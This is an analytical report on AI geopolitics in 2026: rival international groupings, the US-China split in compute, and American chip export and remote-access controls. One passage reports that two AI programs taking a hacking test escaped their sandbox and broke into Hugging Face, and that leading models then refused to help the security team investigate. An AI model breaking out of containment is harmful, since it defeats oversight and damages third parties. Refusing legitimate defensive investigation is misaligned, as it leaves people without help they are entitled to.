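More governments have signed a looser text. Thirty-five signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) says that the signatories committed to "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research, and wider access to compute. They also agreed to explore exporting complete AI systems together. Bahrain signed although it was not a member of Pax Silica.

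### The two lists side by side

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ slightly. Helberg put the number at 24 in June. Startmag's article also accounts for 24 members, the EU and 23 countries including the United States. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries and adds the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory.

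| Region | WAICO, 37 countries by early August | Pax Silica, 23 countries and the EU in June |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
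| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | None |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, United States |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom, and the EU |

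These lists contain 59 different countries, so 134 of the UN's 193 members are on neither. The EU's signature arguably covers all 27 of its member states, only six of which signed for themselves. Counting the other 21 as Pax Silica countries would leave 113 on neither list, still more than half of the UN's members. Each side has since gained one member, which barely changes the totals but could add to the overlap.

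WAICO and Pax Silica share only one member, fewer than they would if both had recruited at random. On its own, this looks like evidence for the rival camps that the CCTV reporter described in June. About a third of WAICO's members are African, while Pax Silica has no African members. In Southeast Asia, seven countries joined WAICO and two, Singapore and the Philippines, joined Pax Silica.

But a full bloc needs its own technology and suppliers as well as members, and neither grouping requires its members to buy from one side. China has said that WAICO members may cooperate with anyone. Xi has also promised AI application centres to six regional groupings, whose members include ten of the 23 countries in the American grouping, Pax Silica: India, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, the Philippines, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama.

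A smaller group within Pax Silica is closer to a bloc. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The nine partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Kazakhstan and the EU did not sign, nor did the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

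Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten countries "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. That accusation goes too far for now, because the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). If those groups agree on common limits on what members may sell to China, the accusation will be much fairer.

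### Reasons for joining, and for keeping a distance

Governments tend to cite supplies and business as their reasons for joining Pax Silica. Japan said it took part because it values cooperation on economic security with "like-minded countries" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). Singapore's ministry avoided calling the members like-minded and spoke of opportunities for companies and investors. Its caution is understandable, since Singapore trades heavily with China.

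The EU gave both kinds of reason. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions secure supply chains, coordination with trusted partners and new openings for European business. Startmag reports that the EU's member governments approved the signature only after American reassurances, and that eastern members in particular wanted guarantees that AI chips would keep coming. Europe needs Nvidia's chips for its data centres and American industry needs European equipment, so both had leverage. The EU has also kept its own binding AI law, despite delaying parts of it, so its signature is poor evidence that it shares Washington's dislike of regulation.

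Italy's decision shows that ordinary diplomacy can affect these choices. Italian membership seemed uncertain after a public quarrel between Trump and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, but Meloni settled the matter by saying, "Nothing has changed: we will join with conviction."

India is probably the most important developing country missing from WAICO. It often speaks for the Global South itself and has a long border dispute with China, so persuading it to join an organisation led from Shanghai was always going to be difficult. In February, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the speed of the decision was more surprising than the decision itself. India has also signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI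 Supply Chains* (2026) places that declaration in the context of competition with China.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most to win American trust. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where the advanced American chips in its data centres are, who controls them and how they are being used. Middle East AI News reports that G42 offered this as a model for other Pax Silica members. A government that wants many American chips has good reason to offer such proof, whatever it thinks of the rivalry.

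The Philippines' decision to join has met opposition at home. Maxwell (2026) reported in November, in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, that tens of thousands of people there had protested against the planned industrial zone.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave one of the clearer endorsements of WAICO. Xinhua reported that he praised China's leadership and thought the organisation could become a leading international institution on AI. His government had joined Pax Silica only three weeks earlier, as *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) reported on 29 June. Washington has also announced an economic zone for minerals in Kazakhstan. The country lies between Russia and China and has minerals that both China and the United States want. It has long described its foreign policy as "multi-vector", meaning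 that it seeks good relations in several directions, and neither side has turned it away so far.

Most Southeast Asian governments also try to avoid dependence on one power. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* (2026) calls this hedging, the usual term. Thailand's leader, for example, attended the Shanghai conference in July, according to Ng and Chan, but the country was in neither grouping that summer.

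Few governments have publicly explained why they stayed out of WAICO or Pax Silica. Canada has come closest. It attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but did not become a member. Bean reports critics' complaint that the grouping excluded Canada and Mexico, so staying out may not have been entirely Canada's choice. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney argued more broadly that middle powers, countries with some influence but much less than a superpower, should act together because those without a place at the table end up on the menu. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres.

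Other countries that call themselves middle powers are divided. Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia have met since 2013 as MIKTA. Indonesia has joined WAICO, South Korea and Australia have joined Pax Silica, and Mexico and Turkey have joined neither. This is an obvious problem for Carney's idea that middle powers should act together. They could pool data centres or train models jointly, and some may well do so, but they disagree about which superpower they most need protection from.

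### The American case against global rules

Trump stated the American position on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen, China. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he described "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's preferred name for AI in general, as "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He rejected "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and said the United States wouldn't allow it.

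At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He also urged wider use of AI in industry and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation generally. APEC works by consensus and voluntary commitments, so Trump's opposition is enough to keep strict AI rules out of any APEC agreement.

In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Helberg says that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction, and that innovation and private investment are the surest way to broad prosperity. He also told the Financial Times, according to Startmag's summary, that the G7 and G20 are not suited to managing the AI economy. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", which seems to mean a country's freedom to build and adopt new technology,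 to "digital sovereignty", which seems to mean its control over the technology and data within its borders. He associates digital sovereignty with the UN's Global Digital Compact, and thinks the UN approach risks "synchronized mediocrity".

There is a decent case for this view. AI changes faster than treaties do, and a rule that nearly 200 governments can accept is likely to be vague or out of date. Early rules could also protect large companies that can afford to comply, or delay medical and scientific uses that would help poor countries most. Many governments with a vote at the UN censor their own citizens, so Americans who value free speech have reason to worry about what those governments would ask AI companies to do.

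The US position is weakest on risks that cross borders. A model that can find flaws in software threatens hospitals and banks in countries that had no say over its release. Helberg partly acknowledged this when he said that the United States had managed the release of its most advanced models carefully to protect friends and partners from attack. But that arrangement requires partners to trust Washington's decisions. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its two newest models for all foreign nationals, including people from Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technology was compatible with American dominance in it. The administration evidently accepts some rules on AI but objects to letting other governments help write them.

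### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, takes the opposite view. In his July speech in Shanghai, he said that technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all humanity". WAICO does not meet that standard, because 155 UN members do not belong to it.

The UN has two AI bodies of its own that are open to everyone. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote, and limited them to non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and review the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. It resembles the UN's climate panel on a smaller scale, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare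 approaches. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

China and the United States split over the panel in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted on its members. China was among the 117 countries in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had likewise rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies when he addressed the Security Council the previous September.

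In that vote, most of America's allies in Europe and Asia sided with China against Washington, which is some of the best evidence that countries are not simply split into two blocs. These allies want American chips and secure supply chains, but they also want a common scientific account of AI's risks, and these goals are compatible.

At the UN, China and Zambia, a WAICO member, co-chair a Group of Friends on building AI capacity in developing countries. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that a meeting in New York in May drew more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations. Zambia's ambassador said there that AI should be inclusive and serve the development priorities of the Global South. Those aims are also much of WAICO's appeal.

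Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN's work, because the panel can't inspect Chinese laboratories and the dialogue has no authority over what Chinese companies release. China's votes show that it wants the UN to have a role in AI, but not yet that it would accept a UN decision it disliked.

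## How much of the world's AI do the United States and China hold?

About 72 percent of the AI compute that companies have produced since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10 percent to China. The two countries are much closer in the models they release. Neither makes many of the most advanced chips, which come mainly from a Taiwanese company, with memory from South Korea. People almost everywhere use AI in some form. So Mao's claim that AI is not the preserve of major countries looks quite wrong by some measures and fairly reasonable by others.

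### Where the chips are and who owns them

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). This common description groups the two countries together and so hides how unequal they are.

The 72 and 10 percent figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips go next. It adds the chips that China makes for itself, then converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

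Converting chip counts into computing power greatly reduces China's share. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, says that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. It also says that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

Peak speed is an imperfect measure, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the two chips count the same in H100-equivalents, but the H200 has much more memory, which makes it better at running large models.

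A second method counts chips by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies using sales disclosures and analysts' estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data to derive China's share, measured by electrical power. An earlier count, from May 2025, included only large clusters of AI chips whose location was known. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it covered between 10 and 20 percent of the world total.

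| What the count covers | United States | China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Who owns or uses them |
| Chips by owner (Epoch AI, Europe 2031) | 71% for five companies alone, end of 2025 | About 11%, by power | Who rents them, where they stand, smuggled chips |
| Large clusters by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | Most of the world's compute |

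The 15 and 10 percent figures come from different methods, so the drop between them isn't evidence that China's share fell. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in the cluster data as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Smuggling is probably the largest source of error in the 10 percent figure for China's share. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate draws on known cases of diversion and on evidence from the resale market inside China, including sale contracts and photographs of the chips. If the 10 percent figure missed all of these chips, China's share would rise to about 14 percent using the median estimate and about 20 percent using the top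 of the range.

The United States has an even larger share of the very largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported an Epoch AI list of more than 60 very large AI data centres that were built or under construction in July. Three were in China. One of China's biggest, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

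Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that the United States has 45 percent of the world's data centres. But this estimate counts buildings, so a small one counts as much as Colossus 2, and most data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and hosting websites.

### Standing, owning and using

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer in a third. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded, for each country, what its companies do and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of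 chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

A country's share of computing power depends on whether it is counted by location, owner or user. American companies own many data centres abroad, which count as foreign by location but American by ownership. Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China, and the chips they use are then counted in another country's total.

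*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November, waiting to go to mainland China, because Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the stockpile would add nearly a third to that total once installed.

### How concentrated is compute?

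Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If ten countries each held a tenth of the world's compute, the index would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one country held all of it, the index would be 1.

With Epoch AI's shares since 2022, the calculation is:

- The United States contributes 0.72² = 0.518.
- China contributes 0.10² = 0.010.
- The remaining 18 percent adds almost nothing if it is spread over many countries, and 0.18² = 0.032 if one country holds all of it.

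The total is therefore between 0.53 and 0.56, more than five times the figure for an equal split. Compute is slightly more concentrated than it would be if two countries each held half, which would score 0.5. American antitrust authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 0.18.

Nearly all of this comes from the United States, so as far as compute goes, the complaint that "major countries" own AI applies mostly to the United States. China contributes 0.01, the same as each country would if ten countries shared the compute equally. China has about a sixth of the world's people and a tenth of its AI compute, while the United States has about 4 percent of the people and 72 percent of the compute.

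The result would hold even if the Chinese data contained large errors. If smuggled chips brought China's true share to 20 percent, the American share would fall to about 64 percent and the index would still be at least 0.45.

This concentration is also unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will grow to about 15 percent by 2031, while Europe will own 5 percent and other countries apart from the United States 11 percent. That would still leave 69 percent for American owners, though five-year forecasts in this field deserve little confidence.

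### Who makes the advanced chips?

Making an advanced AI chip takes three main steps. One factory makes the logic die, which does the calculating. Another makes high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the die with data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Advanced packaging then joins the two so closely that they work as one unit.

American companies design most of these chips, but the manufacturing is largely in East Asia. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* names TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix as the suppliers of the critical parts. In chip manufacturing, the major powers are therefore Taiwan and South Korea, which supply both the United States and China.

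Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent, by value, of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. So a country that wanted more AI chips that year would have found factories to make the logic, but very little packaging or memory left to buy.

China still appears to be short of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute inside China, after official Nvidia exports paused.

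China does better under a broader definition that counts AI-related goods. Insurance Business reports that China had the largest share of world exports of these goods in 2025, at 18 percent, ahead of Taiwan at 12 percent. The goods include ordinary semiconductors and many kinds of computing equipment, which matter for building data centres but are easier to replace than TSMC's best chips.

### Money

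The gap is widest in private investment. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's index, gives 2025 totals of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone attracted more than 17 times as much as China. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles an AI model writes, gives the index's world total as $344.7 billion. If that figure is right, the United States received 83 percent of the investment and China less than 4 percent.

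These figures count only private investment in companies. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* points out that they leave out much of what China spends, because Chinese governments invest through "guidance funds", state-backed funds that buy stakes in favoured industries. Machine Herald puts the funds' total at $912 billion between 2000 and 2023. That covers 24 years and presumably many things besides AI, so it can't simply be added to the $12.4 billion, but it does suggest that the 23 to 1 ratio is too high.

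Spending on compute may be a better guide, since much of the money goes there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts it at almost $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with about $670 billion from the largest American companies. That share, about two thirds, is much closer to the compute figures. The American companies spend some of that money on data centres outside the United States.

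### Frontier models and the size of the gap

China's share of the world's leading models is much larger than its share of compute. According to The Next Web, American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice as many as the year before. China had about one-seventh as much compute as the United States.

A count of notable models depends on someone's judgement of what is notable, and it gives a small specialised model the same weight as a very expensive one. Dror Poleg (2026), who writes about technology and the economy, instead weighted the models in an Epoch AI database by their estimated training compute. By August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that compute, even though Poleg divided models with developers in several countries equally among those countries, which may give smaller partners more credit than they deserve.

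Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure compares scores on Arena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Top scores were then around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the stronger model about 56 percent of the time. That's a small advantage for everyday questions, but votes on short answers are weak evidence of how the models compare on long, difficult work.

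*China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3, released in July, third on a leading index of capability, behind two American models. In the newest estimate of the gap, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote on 12 November that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months (Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, 2026).

Three days before Wang's article, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports that it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record, which was also held by an American model. So a Chinese model that is close to the leader one month may be well behind the next. The true gap is probably larger than public rankings show, because they leave out models that companies hold back, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

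A lead of a few months may matter less than the difference in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves. When AI systems do research, a country with nine times the compute can run more of them and try more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. This seems serious, because the American total is split among rivals.

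Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI labs. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of theirs to choose which advertisements and videos people see. The national totals are therefore higher than the amount of compute either country is using for frontier AI today, though a company could move some of its chips to that work later.

### What open-weight models change

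Use is the hardest to measure, especially for models that people can download. A download doesn't show whether anyone ran the model, and a company that downloads it once may serve millions of customers. Revenue is easier to measure, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But someone who runs a Chinese model on their own machines may pay its developer nothing, so revenue understates how widely people use Chinese AI, perhaps by a lot.

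One case shows why people choose open models even when better ones exist. In July, two OpenAI programs taking a hacking test escaped from their sealed computer and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Cain, Hugging Face's security team asked the most advanced American models to help work out what had happened, but they refused because investigating an attack looks much like preparing one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers instead.

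Cain concludes that the United States rents out the best AI and decides what customers may do with it, while China gives away something almost as good. That's roughly right for the largest models, but it leaves out smaller American ones. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from an American non-profit, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, its 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

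Open models also spread abilities that governments may not want to share. In a test by Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. Bogaart and colleagues expect such attacks to become more common as open models improve. A company can close a customer's account on a model it rents out, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied.

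### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Even compressed to 1.4 terabytes, Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. This is the easy part.

The whole model has to fit in the chips' memory to run at a useful speed. Ten H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold the parameters with only about 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and this grows with every user. H200 servers normally hold eight chips, with 1,128 gigabytes in total. That is too little for the model, so a realistic installation has two servers and sixteen chips.

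Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the sixteen would cost several hundred thousand dollars. They would draw about 11 kilowatts at full power, and roughly twice that with cooling and other equipment. A government ministry or a well-funded university in a poor country could afford this, but it would also need access to the chips, reliable electricity and people to maintain them.

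Serving a population would cost far more than running a single installation. If one installation could answer 500 people at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, a service for 100,000 people at a time would need 200 installations, or 3,200 chips, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Many governments could not justify spending that much, and the money would pay only for running a model that someone else had trained.

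A hospital network or a tax office, though, may need only a copy of the model on a few machines. A country that wants to train its own frontier model learns something useful from the download, but it still lacks nearly all the compute it would need.

### Do countries own AI, or do companies?

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Governments have spent little by comparison. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, about 7 percent of what private investors spent in 2025 alone.

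Compute is also less concentrated among companies than among countries. If the five companies held equal shares of their combined 71 percent, they would contribute 5 × 0.142² = 0.10 to the Herfindahl index, the same value that ten equal holders would produce. Their shares are unequal, so the true figure is higher, but probably still far below the 0.53 for countries. Compute looks so concentrated by country largely because all five companies are based in the same one.

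Even the companies that build the best-known models mostly don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI warns that its figure for Chinese compute covers companies based in China and does not mean the state owns the chips, though some of those companies have taken state money.

But owning an AI model doesn't give a company full control over it. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, and Anthropic had to comply even though it owned them. The government's power is also limited. Cain reports that in August the White House asked leading AI companies to review a voluntary plan that would give it 30 days to examine new models before release.

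A small country that wants access to a frontier model therefore has to persuade both the company that makes it and that company's government. The company may refuse because the market is too small or the use breaks its rules, and the government may forbid the sale even if the company wants to make it.

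## What has the United States closed to China, and what remains open?

The United States bars Chinese companies from buying its newest AI chips and the best chipmaking machines. Since November 2026 it has also limited how much American computing power they can rent abroad. It has mostly not restricted published research, open-source software or open-weight models, and some Chinese and American companies still do business with each other in AI and robotics.

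| Point of control | Closed to Chinese companies | Open in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's newest generations | The H200 and similar chips, under licence; weaker chips |
| Chipmaking | The most advanced machines, and high-bandwidth memory sold on its own | Many older machines |
| Cloud | Large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad without a licence | Smaller rentals |
| Investment | American money for advanced chips and for the largest or military AI models | Much civilian AI, sometimes with notice to the US Treasury |
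| Models | Models under special government orders; services that American companies withhold | Open-weight models |

### From the first controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also restricted what "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, could do to help Chinese chipmakers. Earlier American measures had mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei.

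The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia slowed that connection without reducing calculating speed and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

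In January 2026 BIS (2026) opened the way for sales of the H200, which is far faster than the H20. It used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China, but it now judges each one separately. A chip qualifies for this review if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS set the limit to include it. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains banned.

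BIS licences require an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a seller may export no more than half as much computing power as it ships to American customers. That cap is generous, given that China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. The US government also charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

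### How many H200s has China received?

Sellers asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that they are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records.

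Some officials were evidently keen to approve H200 exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to move faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July there had been only "minimal exports".

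By then, the main obstacle was Beijing's limits on imports of the H200 chip. James (2026) reported the first deliveries in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November.

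On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth at least $15 billion. Nvidia may still own many of them, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

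So the H200 remains the best Nvidia chip that China can legally buy, but in early December Nvidia isn't delivering it.

### Machines, money and models

The controls on chipmaking equipment probably do more lasting harm to China than the controls on chips, because they limit what it can make for itself. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. In December 2024 BIS tightened the equipment rules again and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips.

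These controls depend on allies. The Netherlands and Japan have their own rules, which don't always match the American ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a Senate proposal would compel them to match.

Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that make advanced chips, develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or train AI models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must also tell the Treasury about deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ operations. In late 2025, Congress wrote these limits into law and told the Treasury to extend them.

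American law has no general licence requirement for AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have created one for the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and has now repealed it. To keep a model from foreigners, the government has to issue a special order, as it did to Anthropic in June.

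American AI companies are often stricter than the law requires. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based.

### Renting chips in other countries

For most of this period, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore use Nvidia's best chips to serve customers in Beijing.

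On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence to buy chips anywhere in the world, including through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. A spokesperson said the requirement dated from 2023, but the government had caused confusion in May 2025 when it stopped enforcing the Biden rule.

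BIS (2026) closed the rental gap in November with a rule to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". BIS says in the release, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies from certain places. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale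 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group of them, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H200s. A company renting just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, or run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at sixteen chips each. The limit therefore leaves room for ordinary business and a fair amount of research, but it is too low to train a 2026 frontier model in any reasonable time.

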